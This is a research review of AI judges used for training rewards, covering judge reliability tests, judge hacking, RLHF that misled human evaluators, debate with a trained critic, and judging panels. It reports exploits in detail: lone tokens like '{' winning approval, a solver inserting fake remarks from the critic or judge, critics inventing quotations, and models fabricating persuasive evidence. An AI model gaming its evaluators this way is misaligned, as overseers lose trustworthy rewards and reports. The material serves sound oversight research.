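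### Stress-testing a judge before using it

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that automates such tests. The tool makes edited versions of examples with known scores. Some edits, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or making the text longer or shorter, should leave the score unchanged. Others reverse the meaning, so the judge should change its verdict. The tool also includes unchanged copies, and a person can review the edits before they go to the judge.

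Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four judges, with about ten examples in most tests. They conclude that changes in layout usually did more damage than changes in wording, but the results on unchanged copies make this less certain. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score to between 35% and 53% of essays with altered layouts and to only 37.5% of unchanged copies, so layout can't explain most of the failures.

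On FORTRESS, a set of answers to requests that could threaten public safety, the judges gave the expected verdict on 83% of unchanged copies and 57.5% of paraphrases. When an edit reversed the correct verdict, they were right only half the time. A tool that tested only edits that shouldn't change the verdict would miss this failure, and would give a perfect score to a judge that never changed its verdict. Edits that preserve meaning can also inflate scores, so a developer should expect some people to use them deliberately.

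Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four judges, did best on FORTRESS and on HarmBench, another set of potentially harmful answers. It also tied with GPT-4o for first on records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. In that test, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations that the tool had inserted and wrongly flagged 1 of 16 corrected records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 violations and wrongly flagged 4 records. Both were right 81% of the time, but using Claude's verdicts as rewards would have rewarded more than twice as many violations as using Gemini's.

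## What happens when a model is trained to win the judge's approval

When a model is trained on a judge's verdicts, a small bias in the judge can become the model's main source of reward. This can happen even if the bias is never described to the model, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts.

### How training finds the judge's errors

Suppose a model can solve 30% of a set of hard problems, and the judge accepts 85% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. An honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.40. If a certain confident opening makes the judge accept 60% of answers, right or wrong, training will favour that opening, because it earns 0.60 even if the model never solves a problem. If the model could solve 90% of the problems, honest attempts would earn about 0.79, and training would favour them instead.

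Training can reward a trick only if the model sometimes produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied AI judges that had the correct answer in front of them and only had to say whether the model's answer matched it. Some still accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers planted 14 such patterns in a small model's fine-tuning data, because the model almost never produced them by itself. They then trained the model on the judge's verdicts, and predicted which pattern would take hold first from its exposure:

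$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times \text{FPR}.$$

Here N is the number of answers in each training step (256), p is the share of answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times the pattern earns a reward per step at the start of training.

In all 12 of the main runs where a pattern took hold, the first one to do so had the highest exposure. The judge accepted that pattern at the highest rate in only six of those runs. In one test, the judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%, but "{" took hold first because the model produced it several times as often. "Thought process:" had replaced it by the end of training.

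A more accurate judge isn't necessarily harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges that were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on ordinary answers. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

The model exploited judges only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. The training method helps to explain this. The model answers each problem eight times, and training compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of

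$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

When the judge accepts six of the eight, the weight is about 0.5. When it accepts only one, the weight is about 2.5, so a single mistaken verdict on a hard problem has a large effect. Developers will most want judges for hard problems, where they can't easily check the answers themselves.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

The usual sign of judge hacking is that reward keeps rising while the share of correct answers stays flat or falls. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the smaller model's results on new problems before training and after 150 steps.

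| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

In the first two rows, the judge ended up accepting practically everything, so its verdicts carried almost no information and its MCC must have been close to zero. The mistakes could be very simple. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

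When Wang trained the models on correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about five percentage points, which shows that it could have improved. The smaller model made no clear gain even then, so the judges were not the only reason it failed to improve, though they do seem responsible for its decline.

A developer without an answer key would see only the rising acceptance rate, which looks like success. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar collapse late in training. Giving the evaluating model the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented it, but this requires someone to know those answers.

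### How a few wrong verdicts become a rule

A judge that keeps rejecting the same kind of correct answer can also do damage. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering raised a model's expected reward only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

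The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. A strict AI judge rejected 11 of these answers because the researchers had set it to accept only answers it rated above 98% likely to be correct. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including ones that weren't in the training questions. It could still name 94% of them correctly when the researchers stopped it from saying "I don't know".

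Yue and Vance then changed only those 12 verdicts, using a more lenient judge's decisions for everything else. The model refused 5% of the former capitals when all 12 verdicts were favourable and 90% when all 12 were unfavourable. A developer couldn't have seen the loss in the overall accuracy and refusal rates they would normally watch.

When the judge's mistakes had no pattern, the model usually memorised the wrong answers the judge rewarded but did not make similar mistakes on new questions. A systematic error affects far more answers because the model can recognise the type of question or style of answer that the judge treats differently.

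### Training that misled human evaluators

People's approval can also rise without any improvement in the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks and had people evaluate the models' work before and after training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer against the story. In the other, the model wrote a program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs.

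Training used automated rewards in place of human judges. For the stories, the rewards came from a model trained to predict human judgments, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest official tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually tried only two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
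|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they weren't being careless. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written after training passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to find.

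*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems with this training. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short. The reward model did not receive the stories, so it could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded.

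Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with general preferences as the reward. They used a newer model that could read the whole story, gave the reward model the story as well, and had the trained model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they removed the story information again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

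They didn't repeat the study with people or the other two training setups. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained, so the experiment still shows that people can be exploited in this way. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF leads to this. The flawed version is closest to a situation in which neither the model nor the judge can find out the truth, so training can reward only persuasion.

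### Training with a critic

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent could stop a model from exploiting its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. This is the experiment in which Bob criticised Alice's cubic equation. Alice and Bob were the same model with different instructions, and training improved it in both roles. Each could reason privately before writing anything the other or the judge would see.

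The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge read Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. In the other, a program rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, which gave an estimate of how well the model could do with perfect rewards. The table shows the highest accuracy each version reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
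|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as recovering 45% of the performance gap:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 0.45.$$

Replacing the judge with an answer key would have added 4.7 percentage points, and adding a critic gained 2.1 points, or about 45% of that gap. This percentage is sensitive to small errors because the gap is so narrow. The answer-key score also comes from a single training run, compared with three runs without a critic and four with one. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its estimated range, the critic's gain would be about 66% of the gap.

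After the peak, Alice's reward kept rising without a critic, while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with no answer key couldn't have known when to stop training the version without a critic, but could have let the debate version run.

Without a critic, Alice learned to fill its solutions with remarks that appeared to come from Bob or the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter in a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the eighth has been typed by lunchtime, and Alice had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that the ninth letter arrived next and was typed first in the afternoon, which gives 128 orders. The correct answer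 is 704, because the ninth letter may have been typed before lunch or may arrive later in the afternoon. Alice wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws", though this version had no Bob, and the judge accepted the solution.

The judge also became less thorough. During training without a critic, its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it tended to repeat Alice's steps instead of checking them.

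Bob's presence can make such tricks earn less than honest attempts. In the earlier invented example, the confident opening earned 0.60 and an honest attempt 0.40. Suppose that, after hearing a critic, the judge accepts 75% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong ones and only 25% of answers that use the trick. Honest attempts now earn Alice about 0.30, which is less than before but more than the 0.25 she gets from the trick. This may be roughly what happened in the experiment, although Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge accurate.

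Bob didn't have to be honest for this to work. Early in training he often followed his instructions to confirm correct solutions, but his reward favoured attacking them, and late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. The developers would use only Alice's first answer after training, so Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts.

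Rewards also overrode Alice's instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer, its accuracy started much lower but rose during training to about the same peak as before, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A model that has learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

Several simpler defences failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. In preliminary tests, a critic that didn't learn during training was no better than no critic.

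### A weaker judge and another round

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped keep up the judge's MCC and raised Alice's accuracy, and letting Alice reply to the critic improved both further. When Alice could reply, training with the weakened judge made Alice nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critic but no reply. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

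The arguments were poor. With the weakened judge, Bob often made up quotations or claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice answered in bold text and capital letters. The judge did better after hearing both sides, perhaps because Alice could at least point out what Bob had made up.

Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang asked whether this depends on the gap in ability between the two or only on how good the judge is. A small model with a judge about six times its size learned to fool it 3.5 times sooner than a larger model with a judge about five times its size. The first judge had a bigger advantage over its model, but the second was the better judge. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training also tended to end up less badly fooled. The study had only 12 combinations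 of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. Under either explanation, the practical lesson for a developer may be that a judge much more capable than the current model can still be too weak to train it.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

With no limit on length, Bob's criticisms grew longer and longer until Bob won almost every time. The judge favored length, as many AI judges do even without such training. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right or wrong, Alice earns little more reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one.

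Bob also had an advantage because he could read Alice's solution before deciding how to attack it, while Alice had to prepare for any possible objection. The researchers balanced the game by reducing the reward for criticisms that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Alice's original solution had no word limit. Training went similarly with all three limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

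A word limit makes it harder for Bob to overwhelm the judge, but it can also stop him from explaining a real mistake. One sentence was enough to say that no suitable numbers existed for Alice's cubic equation. But a flaw that depends on several earlier steps might take 300 words to explain to a judge that couldn't have found it alone. If Bob can't explain it within the limit, Alice can keep making the mistake and being rewarded for it.

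The need for a limit also weakens the case for debate as a general solution. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained with debate will probably learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. The researchers could tell that the unrestricted version had failed because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, a developer would find it much harder to choose the right limit.

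### When the critic hacks the judge but accuracy still rises

A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss had a more mixed result. It also trained a model on mathematics using a solver, a critic and a weaker AI judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution with harsh, spurious objections. In a version with four turns, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then attack it in the final message, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

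A solver could improve while its judge gets worse. In an invented example, half the solutions are correct. At first, the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to exploit the judge, the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 5% |
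| Judge's accuracy | 75% | 62.5% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Correct solutions among those accepted | 69% | 86% |

The judge is worse by either measure, but a correct solution is now six times as likely to win as a wrong one, up from just over twice as likely. Training therefore still favors correct solutions, though the solver will win less often and may learn more slowly. A falling MCC is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that training has gone wrong. The same fall would be much more dangerous if it came from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

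Kenton and colleagues think their results were better partly because their problems were harder. The other experiment's model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve nearly all of its problems, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words, to leave room for improvement. If a solver is nearly always right, a critic rewarded for winning has few real mistakes to find and more reason to invent them. Letting the critic speak last probably made this worse. The two experiments also differed in their models, judges, prompts and word limits, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

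Guan and Hou report another negative result in *When Debate Fails*. They trained AI models to play the prover–estimator game on long reading tasks, and training converged on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, even though the rewards closely followed the theory.

### Does the critic have to learn?

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to measure separately how much debate gains from having a critic and from training it. Training every combination would have been expensive, so the group imitated training by generating many responses and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. In a longer version, it also wrote 20 replies to each criticism, which brought the total to more than 50,000 messages per problem, at a cost of about $500.

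The group could then calculate what would happen if the solver drew n solutions at random and used the one the judge liked best. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among all 50, its chance of selection is

$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^{n}.$$

Every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1, but the judge's favourite has an 18% chance when n = 10. Increasing n therefore simulates stronger training to please the judge. The same method can favour the criticisms that most turn the judge against a solution.

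Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best on a set of programming problems raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a critic generally improved accuracy on grid puzzles and formal proofs too. But selecting the most effective criticisms made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary critic that followed its instructions.

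This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. One reason may be that choosing among 50 solutions puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run does. It also treats each problem separately, whereas a model in training can find a trick on one problem and reuse it on thousands of others. A fixed critic might catch ordinary mistakes but fail against a solver that had trained for weeks to get past it.

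Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that such general tricks are easy to learn. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice hacked the judge sooner. Alice's reward gains also carried over to new problems better than the gains from training on correct answers did. A remark that impersonates the judge can work on any question, but knowing how to solve one equation may not help with the next.

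The evidence on both sides of this comparison is inconclusive. Arcadia Alignment's main results cover only 28 problems, its judges gave a verdict without reasoning, and the group says it can't tell whether optimising the critic helps. Kenton and colleagues mention their fixed critics only as preliminary tests. Training the same solver once against a fixed critic and once against a learning one, with the same judge, would be a more direct test.

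### What mathematics can't test

Mathematics lets experimenters measure judge hacking precisely, because they can compare each final answer with the correct one. It probably also makes the critic's job easier. Bob can point to an equation with no solution, and the judge can check it. If Alice had summarised a long report instead, Bob might object that her summary gave too little weight to one finding, and the judge couldn't settle the disagreement by calculation. Persuasive but empty objections could be much harder to reject in tasks like that.

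In one way, though, the experiment was harder for the judge than a debate needs to be. Only Alice's final answer counted, so a judge that found a mistake in the reasoning still had to work out the correct answer to be sure of the verdict.

A further test suggests that this judge was hard to help. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues trained him on the correct answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

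The judge and the debaters also came from the same family of models, so they may have shared some blind spots. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate works only if both players are trying to win. Models that already had a common aim of their own could agree to mislead the judge, and none of these experiments tested that.

For tasks without a definite answer, they suggest training with a small judge and measuring the results with a much stronger one. This would show whether the trained model had learned to exploit weaknesses that only the small judge has. But if both judges preferred the same kind of empty but impressive writing, the stronger judge's scores would rise along with the reward, and the experiment would not reveal the problem.

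## Panels, mixed panels and rules for judging

Critics and word limits change what a judge reads. A developer can also change how the judging is done, by asking several judges for a verdict or by giving one judge rules to follow. Researchers have tried some of these changes on AI arguments, while others come from courtrooms and are still proposals.

### When a majority is more accurate than its members

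The French philosopher Condorcet gave the classic argument for panels in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers, each judge is more likely than not to pick the right one, and the judges' errors are independent. A majority is then right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each of n judges is right with probability p, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

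$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k judges are right. For three judges who are each right 65% of the time, there is a 27% chance that all three are right and a 44% chance that exactly two are, so the majority is right about 72% of the time.

| Each judge's accuracy | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | 80% |
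| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

When judges are wrong more often than right, majority voting makes errors more likely. People who began the technology debates with a false general belief were right 44% of the time afterwards. If their errors were independent, a majority of seven such people would be right only 37% of the time.

Voting also fails when judges share an error. If all seven believe that 57 is prime, the panel is as easy to fool as one judge. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two assumptions about voters, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension.

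An invented example shows how a good average can hide the problem. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on ordinary questions, which make up four fifths of the total, and 25% of the time on misleading ones. Their average is still 65%, but a majority of seven is right only 76% of the time, compared with 80% if each judge were right 65% of the time on every question. Adding more judges can't raise the panel's accuracy above 80%. On the misleading questions, the majority of seven is right only 7% of the time, compared with 25% for one judge. A debater that can steer the dispute to those questions would therefore fool the panel more reliably than a single judge.

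### How much AI judges' shared errors cost a panel

The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. However, a developer would need an answer key to know which member was best.

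The paper's estimate that nine judges were worth about two comes from a formula for the effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\varphi},$$

where k is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Here it was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

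Picking judges from different developers didn't help. A panel with the best judge from each of seven model families was worth only 1.9 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Ten people were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so their errors overlapped less, though the answer key here was decided by a majority of people.

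### Combining people's verdicts

AISI leaves open whether pooling several people's verdicts helps. Carro and colleagues tested pooling, confidence weighting and discussion in their debates about unfamiliar technologies.

To pool judgments, the researchers took 216 people who had each judged a debate alone and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. They then worked out how each group would have voted. In the weighted version, a vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, so someone who was 90% sure could outvote two people who were 40% and 45% sure.

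| | Trios right before the debate | Trios right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both rises are statistically significant, but they are measured on the same trios before and after the debate, so they mostly reflect the effect of the debate. Voting also makes that effect look larger. Individual accuracy in these experiments rose from 48% to 59%. If errors were independent, the accuracy of three-person majorities would rise from 47% to 63%, because majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%.

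Comparing the trios' 62.5% or 65.3% with the individuals' 59% gives a better measure of the benefit of voting. The gain is a few points, which could be chance with 72 trios. Weighting by confidence changed the result by only two trios. Carro and colleagues also found the limit that the theorem predicts for misconceptions. In trios where most members had started with a false general belief, the weighted vote rose from 19% to 44%, still below half.

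Group discussion did not improve judges' accuracy in another experiment. After judging a debate, 127 people discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Six people corrected a mistake during the discussion and seven made a new one, leaving accuracy at about 62%. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

Discussion has helped in other settings. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) in which one minute of discussion in small groups produced better judgments than combining those of individuals. The results probably differed because members of the groups judging debates had all read the same debate and been told not to look anything up, so they had little new information to share.

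### Discussion among AI judges

Carro and colleagues also built panels of AI judges. Most consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Some copies' instructions included a true general belief about the technology, and the others' included a false one. The majority was always two to one or four to three, and it held the true belief in half the panels. Some panels voted, and others discussed the debate for three rounds.

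The percentages in this table are for whole panels when judges voted or had to reach a consensus, and for individual judges in the other discussions.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, simple vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Seven copies, simple vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Three copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Seven copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
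| Three copies, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three copies, consensus required | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three varied judges, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven varied judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any procedure. This is unsurprising because half the panels had a majority with a false belief, and those judges usually followed it, so a vote could hardly be right much more than half the time. The experiment shows that voting doesn't correct a shared false belief, but it didn't test how well voting works among AI judges that hadn't been told what to believe.

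Requiring consensus significantly lowered accuracy, from 49% to 44%. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted the panels that never agreed, about 4% of the total, as wrong. A developer could instead withhold the verdict when a panel deadlocks.

The judges also tended to conform to the panel's majority view. In panels of three copies, 25% of judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Conformity helps a panel when most members are right, but when most are wrong, it removes dissent that might have warned a developer.

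Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive than right ones among copies of one model. Minority judges with a true belief gave up the correct answer in 26% of cases, while those with a false belief adopted it in 18%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also note that judges with a false belief may simply have followed their instructions more strictly.

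Discussion worked better in the varied panels, whose judges came from five models. With seven such judges, those in the minority who held a wrong answer switched to the correct one 28% of the time, while those who held the correct answer abandoned it 11% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy by a significant six points, but the debate before it had lowered accuracy by three, so the judges finished three points above where they had started. With three varied judges, the gain was not significant.

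Either the different models or the judges' personal profiles may have helped. The researchers gave each varied judge a profile with details such as religion, gender and political affiliation, but gave the copies of Claude no profiles. Testing panels of Claude copies with profiles, and panels of different models without them, would show which change mattered. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting in varied panels, the version closest to the varied juries that Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest using against judge hacking.

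Discussion also did badly in a test that used ordinary chatbot answers instead of debates. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. They measured the share of pairs for which the two orders gave conflicting verdicts. In the harder half of the test, one model wrote all six answers.

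| Judging arrangement | Conflicting verdicts, easy pairs | Conflicting verdicts, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three strong models, alone | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Vote of the three strong models | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best of three weaker models, alone | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Vote of the three weaker models | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Copies of Qwen3-4B after discussion | 33.4% | 65.1% |
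| Qwen3-30B, alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Copies of Qwen3-30B after discussion | 26.1% | 51.8% |

Voting made verdicts slightly more stable, while discussion among copies with different assigned roles mostly made them less stable. Cutting the discussion to one round, changing a role or having all the copies speak at once didn't solve the problem. The last row is the one exception, and it may be due to a poor baseline, since Qwen3-30B judging alone gave conflicting verdicts on only 41% of hard pairs in the paper's main results.

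A judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on this measure. But the models with more conflicting verdicts also tended to make more errors on two other tests with known answers.

### Panels of people and AI judges

People and AI judges might be more useful together if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues put one person in a chat with two AI judges, one from Google and one from Anthropic, after all three had judged the same debate. One AI judge defended the true statement and the other defended the false one. Nobody told the person that the other two judges were AI systems.

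The 105 people's accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the chat. During the chat, nine people corrected a wrong answer and six abandoned a right one, so the final rise could easily be due to chance. The AI judges improved after the debate but lost most of that gain in the chat. Accuracy rose from 84% to 99% and then fell to 88% for those with a true belief, and rose from 22% to 33% and then fell to 24% for those with a false one.

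This arrangement was closer to a second debate than to a panel, because the researchers set the two AI judges against each other and the group never gave a joint verdict. It doesn't test the simplest use of a mixed panel, which is to compare independent verdicts from a person and an AI judge.

The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how accurate verdicts would be if a developer kept only those on which a person and an AI judge agreed. People were right about 70% of the time, GPT-4o with a human profile was right about 78% of the time, and the two agreed in 66% of debates. If these figures all apply to the same debates, both were right in 57% and both wrong in 9%. The kept verdicts would then be about 86% accurate, but the developer would lose a third of the debates. When the two disagreed, the AI judge would have been right about 62% of the time.

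Carro and colleagues also cite Abels and Lenaerts (2025), who found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and AI models did better than groups of only people or only models, though those groups weren't judging AI debates. Training could also change the result, because a debater rewarded only when both judges accept its answer would learn the arguments that fool both.

### Checklists and written reasons

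Courtroom judges are trained to weigh arguments they did not make, but they often rely on quick intuition. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, gave 252 Florida trial judges three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One puzzle asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but 69% of the judges said 10 cents and only 28% were right. The judges who said 10 cents estimated, on average, that 91% of their colleagues would get the puzzle right, compared with an average estimate of 65% among those who answered correctly. The judges who made the mistake therefore found the question easier.

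Intuition affected legal decisions too. In one experiment, judges set damages for a teacher who had lost his right arm in a road accident. Those who heard that his lawyer wanted "a significant monetary payment" awarded an average of $808,000, while those who heard a demand for $10 million awarded an average of $2.21 million. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews later research and also concludes that judges rely heavily on intuition.

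As remedies, Guthrie and colleagues suggest that judges could state their reasons before announcing a decision, work through a checklist, or have more time and better feedback. Courts could also divide the work, so that the judge who hears a $10 million demand during settlement talks isn't the one who sets the damages.

They didn't test these reforms on judges. Their best evidence for checklists comes from medicine, where a computerised reminder system cut the share of unsafe diagnostic assessments from 45% to 33%. They also note that having to give reasons can make people worse at tasks that depend on intuition, and that judges sometimes look at only a few items on a list.

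There is some direct evidence on rules for AI judges. Feng and colleagues had each judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%, apparently because the judges had been changing their standards from pair to pair. The closest test in AI debates is by Elasky and colleagues, who told judges to trace an example. The weaker judges often ignored the instruction, and another judge sometimes carried it out wrongly.

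Splitting the judging of AI debates between two models would be easy to try. One model could put both sides' arguments into the same plain format and delete any remarks that pretend to come from the judge. The other could then read the result and decide. This remains a proposal, and the first model would give debaters a new target to exploit.

### Judging in both orders

Position bias was severe in some of the smaller AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested. With no implanted belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B was right 68% and 27% of the time, so most of its drop in accuracy after debates came from debates where the true side argued second. With implanted beliefs, these models again did better when the true side argued first, but Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect.

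If the debaters write at the same time, a developer could judge every debate in both orders and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. The researchers used the same debates in both orders, so their figures set limits on how well this would work. Llama would keep at most 59% of its verdicts, and at least 72% of those would be right, up from 63% overall. Gemma would keep at most 60%, but no more than 46% of those would be right, because the rule removes only the errors that depend on order and Gemma made many others.

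### Abstaining when unsure

A judge that can decline to give a verdict may reward fewer wrong answers. Discarding the least confident human verdicts raised accuracy in the technology debates, but this was done in a reanalysis after the judging was finished. People might report their confidence differently if they knew it decided whether their verdict counted.

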